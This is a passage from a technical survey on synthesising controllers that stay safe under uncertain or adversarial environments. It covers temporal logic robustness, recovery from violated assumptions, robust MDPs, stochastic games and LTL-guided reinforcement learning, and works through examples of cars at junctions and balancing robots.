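A program starts with V = l at the end of the period and works backwards. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present distance to danger. The second describes how the guaranteed distance changes under the control input that most increases it and the disturbance that most reduces it. For dynamics of the form Ax + Bu + Ew, the maximum and minimum can be taken in either order because u and w appear in separate terms.

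V also measures how safe a state is. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 78 metres to stop. If the car 100 metres ahead stops instantly, V is 100 − 78 = 22 metres. V is usually computed on a grid, which at 100 points per dimension needs a million points for three dimensions and a trillion for six.

### Scoring a plan with signal temporal logic

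LTL has no clock and treats each proposition as either true or false. Yin and colleagues describe two extensions. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. For example, F_[4,5] p means that p holds at some moment between 4 and 5 time units from now. Signal temporal logic (STL) also lets formulas refer to real-valued quantities, such as "the gap is at least 5 metres".

An STL formula has a numerical score as well as a truth value. A condition of the form μ(x) ≥ 0 has the score μ(x). "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the lowest score in its time interval, and F takes the highest. If the score is positive, the formula is true and stays true if every μ changes by less than the score.

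Consider this requirement, with the gap in metres, the speed in metres per second and the time in seconds:

G_[0,10](gap − 5 ≥ 0) ∧ F_[8,10](1 − speed ≥ 0).

If the smallest gap is 7 metres and the lowest speed between seconds 8 and 10 is 0.5 metres per second, the two parts score 2 and 0.5, and the whole formula scores 0.5, the lower of the two. Taking the lower score compares metres with metres per second. If the designer measured speed in kilometres per hour and kept the same numerical limit, the second part would score 1.8.

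Robust control looks for commands that maximise the lowest score any disturbance could cause. If the motion and conditions are linear, this becomes an optimisation problem with yes/no variables for the conditions at each time step. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. There are also infinitely many possible disturbances, so in 2015 Vasumathi Raman and colleagues planned against a short list of them, searched for one that defeated the plan, added it to the list and repeated the process.

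Even an optimal list of commands can be much weaker than a controller that reacts. In five steps, the pushes on the balancing robot can add up to a lean of 5.3 degrees, because the lean caused by each push grows by half at every later step, so no fixed list of five commands can guarantee a lean below 5 degrees. A controller that measures the lean at each step can keep it below 5 degrees forever if the initial lean is no more than 1.2 degrees. A planner can recover much of this advantage by replanning after every step.

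### When the car ahead stops dead

All these guarantees depend on W. If a disturbance lies outside W, or another driver breaks an assumption, a controller synthesised for "A implies B" no longer has to satisfy B.

The car-following game with bounded braking assumes that the car ahead loses at most 1 unit of speed per step. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed 3 with a gap of 4 cells, and the car ahead hits a lorry and stops within one step. If our car holds its speed during that step, which was safe under the assumption, it ends up at speed 3 with a gap of 1 and cannot avoid a crash. If it starts to brake instead, it ends up at speed 2 with a gap of 2 and can still stop in time. But once the assumption is broken, the specification no longer requires it to keep braking. A controller that looks up a safe action for each state may keep braking anyway, but one that stores its strategy as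 an automaton may have no transition for the sudden stop.

The table shows the outcome if our car starts at speed 3 and brakes fully from the first step. The column headings give the speeds of the car ahead.

| Gap | 3, 2, 1, 0 (as assumed) | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 0 (stops dead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no crash | crash at speed 2 | crash at speed 2 |
| 2 | no crash | crash at speed 1 | crash at speed 2 |
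| 3 | no crash | no crash | crash at speed 1 |
| 4 or more | no crash | no crash | no crash |

Ordinary synthesis treats all four rows as equally safe. In 2016 Dallal, Neider and Tabuada proposed ranking such states by the number of unmodelled disturbances the controller can survive. Their approach still treats the environment's normal moves as an opponent's moves, but treats disturbances as extra moves that are expected to be rare.

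The ranking uses a series of safety games. W₀ is the ordinary winning region. Wₖ₊₁ is the largest subset of Wₖ in which the controller always has an action that

- stays in Wₖ₊₁ after every normal move;
- stays in Wₖ after a disturbance.

The controller can survive k disturbances from any state in Wₖ. If two successive sets are equal, it can survive any number of disturbances from any state in that set. A game with N states needs at most about N rounds, each taking linear time. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann later extended the idea to many other objectives, including parity games, and showed that it requires only polynomially more computation than ordinary synthesis.

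In the car example, each unit of speed that the car ahead loses beyond the assumed limit counts as one disturbance. With both cars at speed 3, our car can survive no disturbances at a gap of 1 or 2, one at a gap of 3, and any number at a gap of 4 or more. A controller that maximises the number of disturbances the car can survive slows to speed 2 when the gap is 4, where an ordinary controller may hold speed 3. The more cautious controller still satisfies the original specification, but it sometimes drives more slowly to guard against a disturbance that may never occur.

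### Recovery after a violation

Surviving one dead stop is enough in the car example, since the car ahead has to pull away before it can stop again. For other systems, the time between violations matters. Suppose the balancing robot sometimes receives a push of 1.1 degrees, although the designer assumed a maximum of 0.4. If its lean was at most 0.4 before the large push, the motor cancels the old lean and the new lean is 1.1. After that, if every ordinary push makes matters as bad as possible, the lean at successive steps is

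1.05, 0.98, 0.86, 0.69, 0.44, 0.40.

A second large push immediately after the first would bring the lean to 1.75 degrees, which is outside the safe set. The robot can survive large pushes indefinitely if at least five ordinary steps separate them, but with only four, the third large push can take the lean past 1.2 degrees.

In 2014 Ehlers and Topcu gave a synthesis method for this kind of requirement, in which a controller must tolerate k violations and then gets a period without violations to recover. They change a GR(1) specification so that ordinary GR(1) tools can solve it. In a simple version, one counter records the recent violations and another counts the steps since the last one. With a recovery period of T steps, these counters multiply the number of states by at most (k + 1)(T + 1). A designer can try several values of k and T and choose the best realizable combination.

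### Damage in proportion to the violation

A controller that cannot avoid all damage can still limit it. At a gap of 3, for example, full braking reduces the crash speed from 3 to 1.

In 2009, Roderick Bloem and co-authors proposed a numerical limit for errors from which a system can recover. A controller is k-robust if the number of its errors never exceeds k times the number of environment errors, plus a constant. In the flight control example, if too many planes arrive at each of ten steps, the number of steps at which a 2-robust controller fails to serve a plane on time is at most 20 plus the constant.

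To test a value of k, a program can turn the problem into a game with a running balance. Each environment error adds k to the balance and each controller error subtracts 1. The controller wins if, with a large enough starting balance, it can always keep the balance from going negative. For a whole number k, standard algorithms solve such games in time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions times k. The program can repeat the test to find the smallest k that works.

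If large pushes can come one after another, the balancing robot falls and never recovers, so no value of k is enough. A ratio is useful only if the controller can recover from every combination of environment errors that the model allows.

### Robust LTL

Tabuada and Neider's robust LTL (2016) grades violations by how persistent they are. It gives "always p" one of five truth values, from best to worst: p always holds, holds from some point on, holds infinitely often, holds at least once, or never holds. The first three are used for soft rules in bounded synthesis.

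Each run receives the best grade that applies. "A implies B" gets the top grade if B's grade is at least as good as A's, and otherwise it gets B's grade. For example, let A be "every push is at most 0.4 degrees" and B be "the lean is always at most 0.4 degrees". If only finitely many pushes are too large, a controller with the top grade must eventually keep the lean at 0.4 degrees or less. The designer writes one ordinary-looking formula and doesn't have to describe each level of failure separately.

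Translating a formula φ into an automaton can produce on the order of 5^|φ| states, compared with 2^|φ| for ordinary LTL. Synthesis is doubly exponential for both.

The grades are less helpful for damage that nobody can undo. Let A be "the car ahead never loses more than 1 unit of speed in a step" and B be "the cars have not crashed". The car ahead cannot break the limit at every step, because it eventually has to speed up again, so A always gets grade 3 or better. After a crash, B's condition never holds again, so B gets grade 4 at best. The top grade therefore requires our car never to crash, whatever the car ahead does. Robust LTL is then as strict as a specification without the assumption, and our car must keep a gap of 4 instead of 1 when both cars are at speed 3.

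### How much deviation can a finished controller tolerate?

A designer may already have a controller and want to know which deviations from the model it can withstand. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) compute the largest disturbance under which a controller designed for an abstraction still satisfies its specification. This limit can differ for each cell and command.

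The method uses the sets that the synthesis algorithm produces in each round. If a disturbance is too small to change any of these sets, synthesis that accounted for it would have produced the same controller, so the existing one is still correct. For safety, the margin is the distance from a command's predicted outcomes to the edge of the winning region. For reaching a goal, the outcomes must stay inside the set from the previous round, since the system also has to make progress.

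An earlier method by Ait Si and colleagues allowed only disturbances that preserve the alternating simulation between the model and the plant. Suppose the drone's corridor has twelve cells of 10 cm, and the controller, designed without gusts, always steers to the middle 10 cm. A gust that pushes the drone just over 5 cm can move it into a cell that is not among the model's outcomes, so the margin under the earlier method is about 5 cm. The drone is safe anywhere in the corridor, so the new safety margin is 55 cm.

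Ait Si and colleagues prove that their new margins are larger than the earlier ones for safety, reachability, and conditions of the form FGp or GFp. Their method also covers LTL formulas that reduce to one of these four cases on the product with a deterministic automaton. They say that resilience measures published in 2025 cover only fragments of LTL over finite traces and lack deterministic procedures for nonlinear systems.

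*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) answers the same question for models that are already finite. A deviation is a set of transitions added to the environment. A controller's robustness is the collection of deviations under which it still keeps the system safe. The designer can supply a constraint that excludes physically impossible deviations, such as the car ahead suddenly jumping backwards.

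Suppose our car and the car ahead both start at speed 3 with a gap of 3 between them, and our car brakes until it stops. We could add up to three transitions to the model, letting the car ahead drop from speed 3 to 1, from 2 to 0, or from 3 to 0. Of the eight possible combinations, including adding none, our car is safe in the four without the drop from 3 to 0. An analyst only has to record the largest safe combination, because a controller that is safe with a set of extra transitions is also safe with any subset of them. This can shorten the record considerably for larger models, since n possible transitions give 2ⁿ combinations.

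### Repairing a strategy

A patrol robot may find a permanent obstacle, such as a wall that is not on its map, that makes part of its strategy impossible to carry out. Synthesising a new strategy for the whole map could take a long time, even though the wall affects only a few states.

In 2013 Livingston, Murray and colleagues proposed a way to patch GR(1) strategies after a designer adds or removes transitions. Their algorithm selects a neighbourhood around the affected states and solves a smaller game there. The new local strategy must take the robot from every point where it can enter the neighbourhood to a point where the old strategy works again. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on a physical robot with a surveillance task.

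The local strategy must also preserve progress towards the goal. Suppose the old strategy numbers the rooms by their distance from the goal, and the robot enters the neighbourhood at room 8 on its way to room 7, which is now blocked. The robot can detour to room 6, but if it detours to room 9, the old strategy will send it back to room 8 and it will loop forever.

The computation a local repair needs depends on the size of the neighbourhood rather than the whole map. If the smaller game has no solution, the program can try a larger neighbourhood, and in the worst case it has to synthesise the whole strategy again. Local repair suits a blocked corridor, but much less so the car ahead that stops dead, because allowing that stop adds transitions to every state in which the other car is travelling at speed 2 or 3, which is half of all the states in the game.

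## Environments that are random, cooperative or self-interested

When the environment is modelled as an opponent in a game, a guarantee fails if any possible behaviour of the environment leads to a violation of the specification, however rare that behaviour is. Designers often also know how likely some behaviours are or what other agents want. For example, they can estimate from traffic counts how often drivers hesitate, and they know that most drivers want to avoid a crash. Several models use such knowledge, and their guarantees depend on it.

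### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the outcome of each action is random with known probabilities. It replaces the transition relation with a function P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Once the controller has a strategy, usually called a policy, only chance determines what happens next, so every LTL formula holds with a definite probability.

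In the left turn, suppose the oncoming car pauses with probability p at each step, independently of earlier steps, and otherwise advances. The fixed plan c7, c8, c8, c4, c9 ends in a collision if the oncoming car pauses exactly once in the first three steps. This can happen in three ways, each with probability p(1 − p)², so the collision probability is 3p(1 − p)². The table compares this plan with other ways of making the turn from the same starting position, assuming both cars move simultaneously.

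| How the turning car drives | Collision probability | At p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| straight through | (1 − p)² | 0.81 |
| fixed plan with a one-step wait | 3p(1 − p)² | 0.243 |
| fixed plan with a two-step wait | 6p²(1 − p)² | 0.049 |
| replanning with the closed model | p(1 − p) | 0.09 |
| entering c4 only if the other car is in neither c3 nor c4 | 0 | 0 |

Driving straight through collides in only 2 of the 8 possible behaviours over three steps, while waiting one step collides in 3. But at p = 0.1, driving straight through is more than three times as likely to end in a collision, because the behaviours that lead to a collision are the common ones.

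Probabilities also remove a liveness problem. In the game, the oncoming driver can stop in c4 for good, so the turning car can guarantee arrival from only 22 of the 27 collision-free states. In the MDP, the oncoming car can still pause forever, but this has probability zero if its probability of pausing is below 1. The turning car can therefore arrive safely with probability 1 from all 27 states, without the assumption GF(oncoming car in c6).

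### The maximal probability of satisfying a formula

For a general LTL formula, the designer again translates the formula into a deterministic automaton and forms its product with the model. The algorithm then looks for accepting end components. These are sets of product states in which the controller can stay forever, visiting every state again and again with probability 1, and in which doing so satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. Satisfying the formula then amounts to reaching one of these sets. The highest probability of doing so from each state, V(s), satisfies

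V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum is over all next states s′, and V is 1 in the accepting end components. Value iteration starts with V = 0 everywhere else and applies the equation repeatedly. Linear programming can solve the same problem in time polynomial in the size of the product.

A deadline makes the left turn a useful example. Let the specification be "reach c9 within four steps without a collision", with p = 0.1 and the cars starting in c7 and c2. The turning car first moves to c8. Working backwards from the last moment at which it can enter c4 gives:

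- After step 2, entering succeeds with probability 0.9 if the oncoming car is in c4 and 0.1 if it is in c3.
- After step 1, if the oncoming car is in c3, waiting succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Entering at once succeeds with probability 0.1.
- After step 1, if the oncoming car is still in c2, entering at once is safe.
- At the start, the maximal probability is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.838.

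Under this policy, the cars collide in the remaining 16.2% of cases. The specification treats a late arrival and a crash as equally bad, so the policy takes any chance of meeting the deadline. The cautious rule in the last row of the earlier table never causes a collision but meets the deadline only 10% of the time. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe specifications that set separate limits on the probability of reaching bad states and on the expected cost of reaching the goal.

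Small risks also accumulate. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing with probability 0.1 at each step, and the warning lamp must show one step in advance whether someone will be there. The best policy is to keep the lamp off, which is right for ten steps in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, but right forever with probability zero. A requirement therefore needs a time limit to be useful when a risk recurs at every step.

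A fully deterministic automaton is sometimes unnecessary. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses limit-deterministic automata, which may guess at first but become deterministic after a certain point. A van that moves at random does not react to the controller's guess that it has parked for good, as a hostile driver could, so the controller can wait until the van's long-run behaviour is settled and then guess correctly.

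### Why a fixed MDP is closed again

An MDP is open in one respect, since the controller cannot choose the outcome of an action and has to observe it. But the synthesis question is whether

∃σ such that Pr_σ(φ) ≥ 1 − ε,

with a tolerated failure probability ε and no quantifier over environments. The designer has already settled how the other drivers behave, by giving each of their moves a probability. The driver in the model cannot learn the turning car's habits or change his mind. The designer can make a pause more likely when the turning car is close, but this reaction is part of the model too, fixed before synthesis begins.

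Even a correct average is not enough. In all three of the following populations, the oncoming car pauses on average in one step out of ten:

| Oncoming drivers | Collision probability of the one-step wait |
|---|---|
| each pauses with probability 0.1 at every step | 0.243 |
| one in ten never moves, and the others never pause | 0 |
| three in ten pause exactly once in the three steps, and the others never pause | 0.3 |

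A traffic survey that recorded only the average would not distinguish them. If drivers' pauses are not independent, 0.243 holds in the model but may be wrong for the road.

### Probabilities known only within limits

Suppose the designer knows only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.1. If p has one fixed value, the collision probability of the one-step wait is between 0.029 and 0.243. Letting p vary on a timetable set in advance does not raise the maximum. But p might also depend on what the driver has already done. The worst case is a pause probability of 0.1 until the first pause and 0.01 afterwards, since a second pause would prevent the collision. Working backwards:

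- If the car has already paused once, it must advance at every remaining step, with probability 0.99 each time.
- If it has not paused in the first two steps, it must pause at the third, with probability 0.1.
- If it has not paused in the first step, the collision probability is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.189.
- At the start, it is 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.9 × 0.189 = 0.268.

This calculation is a small case of a robust MDP, in which the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one value for each. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the model as a game between the controller and an opponent called nature, which picks the worst probabilities in the set. For the probability of reaching a target, the equation becomes

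V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′).

The minimum can be taken separately for each state and action if the set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for the others. The bound of 0.268 comes from a rectangular set. Requiring the unknown p to be the same at every step gives a tighter bound of 0.243, but it links nature's choices and so makes the set non-rectangular. For discounted rewards, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time with convex rectangular sets but is NP-hard with non-rectangular ones, so designers often accept the looser bound.

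In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability, and nature's best choice is easy to compute. Consider a hospital robot that tries to cross a hall:

| Outcome | Chance of eventual success | Limits on the outcome's probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| hits a trolley | 0 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| has to turn back | 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 |
| gets across | 1 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.75 |

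The lower limits add up to 0.81, which leaves a probability of 0.19 to distribute. Nature first raises the probability of the worst outcome to its upper limit, which uses 0.09, then gives the remaining 0.10 to the next worst. The robot's guaranteed chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.84.

The reward the controller can guarantee also depends on whether nature can choose the probabilities in response to the controller's latest action. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, the guaranteed expected reward is 55 if nature can do this and 75 if it cannot. The order of moves matters for the same reason as in the lane game between the car and the van.

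Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2011), in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, combined this approach with LTL. They approximated a dynamical system by a finite MDP with uncertain probabilities and formed its product with an automaton for the LTL formula. They then computed a policy that maximises the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula, and ran it on the original system. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of log(1/ε) times as long as solving the ordinary MDP, so tightening ε from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles this factor.

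The limits usually have to come from data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 900 independent observations are enough to place a pause probability in an interval 0.09 wide with 95% confidence. Halving the width takes four times as many. Fu and Topcu, in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, learn unknown probabilities while controlling the system. Their algorithm finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best, and the number of observations it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP.

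If the true probability lies outside the interval, the bound no longer applies. At p = 0.2, the one-step wait leads to a collision with probability 0.384, above the worst-case bound of 0.268. The rule that keeps out of c4 while the other car is in c3 or c4 is unaffected, because its safety does not depend on p.

### One of several kinds of driver

Uncertainty can also be about which of a few models is right. An oncoming driver may be brisk throughout, pausing with probability p = 0.01, or hesitant throughout, with p = 0.5. Suilen and colleagues use the term multi-environment MDP for a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions. The controller has no direct information about which MDP it is in, but its observations provide evidence. Two pauses in a row multiply the odds that the driver is hesitant rather than brisk by 2,500 (0.5² divided by 0.01²). The best policy may therefore need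 memory, and may also need to randomise.

An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy satisfies a parity condition with probability 1 in both of two environments. When the number of environments is arbitrary, even deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in all of them is PSPACE-complete. The policy's guarantee does not cover a driver whose behaviour matches none of the modelled environments.

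### Stochastic games

A stochastic game can model both uncertainties that have reliable probabilities and those that don't. For example, a manufacturer can measure how often a tyre slips on ice, but may prefer to assume nothing about how another driver will behave. In the turn-based form that *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) defines, each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action, and chance then selects the next state with known probabilities. The controller maximises the probability of success, and the opponent minimises it.

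Let the turning car's wheels spin with probability 0.05 each time it tries to leave c4, in which case it stays there for another step. The oncoming driver may do anything, and the two cars move simultaneously. If the turning car is in c8, its guaranteed probability of a safe arrival depends on where the other car is:

| Oncoming car | Guaranteed probability of safe arrival |
|---|---|
| c0 | 0.999875 |
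| c1 | 0.9975 |
| c2 | 0.95 |
| c3 or c4 | 0 |
| c5 or c6 | 1 |

From c2, the oncoming car reaches c4 just as the turning car should be leaving, so one slip causes a crash. From c1, a crash takes two slips in a row, and from c0 three. If the oncoming car is in c3 or c4, its driver can block the junction forever. An ordinary game would treat the ice as hostile too, so the wheels could spin forever and every entry in the table would be 0.

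A robust MDP is closely related to a stochastic game. The game adds a state after each action, in which nature chooses the transition probabilities, and chance then selects the outcome. If nature may choose any probabilities from 0 to 1, it can select any outcome, which gives the ordinary game against an adversary. Narrower limits on the probabilities bring the model closer to an MDP with fixed probabilities.

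Recent work adds uncertain probabilities to games with an opponent. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) does this for two players who take turns, and describes this as apparently the first such extension. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, allow simultaneous moves and assume the worst probabilities within given limits. They implemented their method for interval probabilities in the model checker PRISM-games and applied it to large benchmarks.

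The 2025 work on planning with LTL uses a different combination, an MDP with set-valued transitions. Each action leads with known probabilities to a set of states, but which state in the set will occur is unknown. For example, a lift might arrive with probability 0.9, while nobody knows which of two doors the passengers will use. The method maximises the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula over these unknown choices.

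### What a coalition can enforce

All the models so far have one controller, and the rest of the world is random or hostile. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), by contrast, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that makes γ true whatever everyone else does.

In *Module Checking of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga and Murano (2015) give the example of a cleaning robot that moves between two cubicles and a controller that opens and closes the gate between them. The robot starts in cubicle 1.

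| Formula | True? |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨robot, gate⟩⟩ F(cubicle 2 clean) | yes |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F(cubicle 2 clean) | no, because the gate may stay shut |
| ⟨⟨gate⟩⟩ G(cubicle 2 not clean) | yes, by never opening |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G(cubicle 2 not clean) | yes, by never moving |

ATL expresses the difference between closed and open synthesis in one symbol. In the left turn, the closed planner asks whether

⟨⟨turning car, oncoming car⟩⟩ (not both in c4) U (turning car in c9),

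while reactive synthesis removes the oncoming car from the brackets. With the cars starting in c7 and c2, the formula is true for the pair and false for the turning car alone.

Jamroga and Murano combine ATL with module checking, so that a designer can check what agents can enforce against users of a particular kind. In their coffee machine, a brewer pours the coffee and a second component adds milk. The brewer alone can serve any customer who never orders white coffee. In ordinary ATL model checking, the formula "if nobody ever orders white coffee, the brewer can serve every customer" is trivially true, because some customers in the full model might order white coffee, which makes the condition false. Module checking avoids this by examining each possible sequence of customers separately. Its complexity is the same for ATL formulas as for CTL formulas.

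A coalition that can achieve a goal will do so only if its members share that goal and follow the same joint strategy. Including an agent in the coalition is therefore easiest to justify when one designer controls all the agents or can bind them by contract.

*Compositional Reactive Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems* (Moarref, 2016) presents a program that generates such contracts automatically. In one example, two driverless vehicles, V1 and V2, must cross the same junction, and only V2 is responsible for avoiding a collision. V2's specification is unrealizable at first, because nothing prevents V1 from stopping in the junction forever. The program proposes the assumption that V1 always eventually leaves, then checks that V1 can guarantee it. V1's controller is then required to satisfy that assumption. If V1 belonged to someone else, V2's designer could not enforce this requirement.

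### Drivers with goals of their own

Other agents may have goals that neither match the controller's nor oppose them. Rational synthesis gives each agent its own temporal-logic formula and assumes that the agent acts to satisfy it. The method relies on Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced the cooperative version in 2010. It produces strategies for all the agents. With these strategies, the system meets its specification and the other agents have no reason to depart from the strategies suggested to them. In 2014 Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi proposed a stricter version that produces only the system's strategy. The specification must hold in every equilibrium that includes this strategy, because the other agents might not follow suggestions. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, like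 ordinary synthesis.

Suppose the oncoming driver's goal is to reach c6 without a collision. If the turning car waits in c8 until the oncoming car is past c4, the oncoming driver can reach c6 and has an incentive to do so. The turning car therefore arrives in every equilibrium, and the driver's goal replaces the assumption GF(oncoming car in c6).

But driving straight through also passes the stricter test. An oncoming driver who knows that the turning car will not stop can avoid a crash by pausing once, and still reach c6. A rational driver does this, so the turning car arrives in every equilibrium, and the definition accepts its behaviour even though it forces others to brake.

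The two strategies fail in different ways if the driver does not behave as the model assumes. The car that waits will wait forever, without causing a collision, if he wants to park in c4, whereas the car that drives straight through may hit him if he is looking at his phone. A designer can avoid such collisions by requiring safety whatever the other driver does, and relying on assumptions about his goals only for progress.

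Equilibria can also fail to determine which action a player should take. He and Parker compute social-welfare optimal equilibria, which maximise the players' combined payoff. In the lane game, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally good equilibria. If a car computes the first and a van driver has settled on the second, they crash. The choice between the two cannot be calculated from the players' goals alone, so countries set a rule for which side to drive on.

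### Seeking help without relying on it

A robot that works beside a person can often finish sooner if the person helps, but should still finish if the person does not. *Let's Collaborate* and its successor deal with robot arms and tasks in LTL over finite traces. The usual approach, min-max synthesis, chooses the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost. *Let's Collaborate* (2022) instead minimises regret, which for a strategy σ is

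max_τ [cost(σ, τ) − min_σ′ cost(σ′, τ)].

Here τ is the person's strategy. Regret is the largest amount by which the robot could do worse than if it had known in advance what the person would do.

For example, a robot can fetch a part from a distant shelf or reach for one on a shared table. The accompanying table shows how much energy the robot uses.

| Robot's choice | Person helps | Person gets in the way | Worst case | Regret |
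|---|---|---|---|---|
| shelf | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| shared table | 4 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Min-max synthesis selects the shelf because its worst case is 10 units, compared with 12 for the table. But if the person would have helped, the robot has wasted 6 units. Reaching across the table wastes at most 2, so minimising regret selects the table. If the person helps with probability q, the table also uses fewer units on average whenever q is more than a quarter, but the robot doesn't need to know q to minimise regret.

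The designer must know the possible moves and their costs, but not the person's intentions. The robot must also stay within a fixed energy budget whatever the person does. With a budget of 12 it may try the table, but with 11 it must use the shelf. *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023) also uses regret because people are usually willing to help, and still guarantees that the robot completes its task. In this example, uncooperative behaviour can raise the cost from 10 to 12 but cannot prevent success.

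This safeguard covers only the moves in the model. If the person can also remove the part and lock the cupboard, neither strategy works.

### People who react to the car

A driverless car can plan its actions using predictions of how human drivers will respond. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues modelled a human driver as choosing the best response to the car's movements, according to preferences estimated from recorded driving. Their planner produced manoeuvres such as merging in front of a person to make them slow down, or backing up slightly at a junction to invite them to go first. The researchers had not programmed these manoeuvres, which followed from modelling the car's influence on the driver.

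A model in which other cars react to the system can be more accurate than one in which their habits are fixed, but it gives the planner an incentive to rely on the reaction. In the left turn, suppose the oncoming car pauses with probability 0.1 while the turning car is in c7, and with a higher probability r once the turning car has moved up to c8. Driving through without stopping then causes a collision with probability 0.9(1 − r).

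| r | Collision probability of driving straight through |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (no reaction) | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 |

If the designer estimates r as 0.99 and the true value is 0.9, the risk is ten times what the planner calculated. An error of nine percentage points is easy to make, especially as the data behind r describe how people responded before the new policy was on the road, and drivers may react differently once they have met many such cars. A robust version could give r an interval. With a lower limit of 0.9, the worst-case collision risk would be 9%.

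## Enforcing specifications on learned controllers

Controllers that learn by trial and error also depend on how other drivers behaved before deployment. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Reinforcement learning needs no transition system, so designers can use it where nobody knows how to write one. But its results hold for the environment in which the agent trained, including the other agents there.

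### Turning a formula into rewards

An LTL formula can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. A deterministic automaton for the formula runs alongside the training environment and updates its state at every step. The agent observes both the environment and the automaton's state, which gives it the memory the task requires, and it earns rewards in the automaton's accepting states. The rewards need scaling because a policy that visits accepting states often for a while and then fails could otherwise earn more than one that visits them rarely but forever.

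Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, solve this for formulas that require goal states to recur forever and bad states to occur only finitely often. A goal state earns 1 − γ_B, and every other state earns nothing. Each step also multiplies all later rewards by a factor, which is γ_B in a goal state, γ_C in a bad state and γ elsewhere. Their experiments used 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.999999. With these values, four kinds of path earn the following totals:

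| Path | Total reward |
|---|---|
| goal state at every step | 1 |
| goal state at every tenth step, no bad states | 0.92 |
| goal states and bad states in alternation | 0.01 |
| five goal states in a row, then none | 0.0005 |

As the factors approach 1 at suitable rates, a policy's expected total approaches the probability that it satisfies the formula.

That probability depends on who else is in the environment. Suppose the car in the left turn trains with oncoming drivers who never pause, and always starts in c7 with the oncoming car in c2. It learns to move up to c8, wait one step, and enter c4 as the other car leaves. It succeeds every time. Now put it on a road where drivers pause with probability 0.1 at each step and both cars move simultaneously:

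- With probability 0.09, it collides in a situation it knows well, because the other car pauses in c4 just as it enters.
- With probability 0.1, the other car pauses at the very first step. The turning car is then in c8 with the other still in c2, a combination that never occurred in training, so training has not determined what it does next.

The controller built from a closed-system plan had the same gap, since its definition allowed any available action once the history left the plan.

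Training with more varied drivers reduces both risks, but the probability of success then applies to that mixture of drivers. If drivers become more hesitant after deployment, that probability changes even though the formula, the automaton and the rewards stay the same. The agent has no explicit assumption that a monitor could check to detect the change.

### Training against an opponent

One answer is to include an opponent in the training. In *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier model-free methods for learning from LTL worked on MDPs and did not consider adversarial environments. They illustrate the difference with a robot that must eventually stay at a charger forever, FG(charging). The "down" route is certain to bring it to the charger eventually. The "up" route also leads to a charger, but with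 probability 0.1 the robot gets stuck there and nobody can move it.

| Route | If nobody moves the robot | If an opponent may carry it off |
|---|---|---|
| down | 1 | 0 |
| up | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent that trains alone has no reason to prefer either route. Against an opponent, the only chance of success is to get stuck.

The learning algorithm, minimax-Q, stores an estimated value for each action in each state. After every move, it adjusts the estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The next state's value is that of the controller's best action if the controller moves next, or of the action worst for the controller if the environment does. During training, the software chooses moves for both the controller and the environment, and it never needs the transition probabilities.

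In the 2020 experiments, a robot on a 5 by 5 grid had to keep visiting two kinds of cell without leaving a safe zone. In response to each command, the environment could make the robot slip sideways with a total probability of up to 0.2. After 128,000 episodes, the robot had learned to avoid suitable cells in the top corners, where the environment could push it out of the safe zone. In a second task, another agent pursued the robot. The two agents had 625 possible combinations of positions, and learning took 512,000 episodes.

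For some formulas, the 2020 method guarantees only a lower bound on the probability of success, whereas the 2021 method covers every LTL formula in principle. On one of the 2021 method's grid tasks, an older method failed to converge within a billion steps because the chance of earning any reward was 10⁻⁸. Bozkurt and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to move between two targets while avoiding a ball, which an opponent placed at one of five random positions. The arm nearly reached its best performance after about 1.4 million steps.

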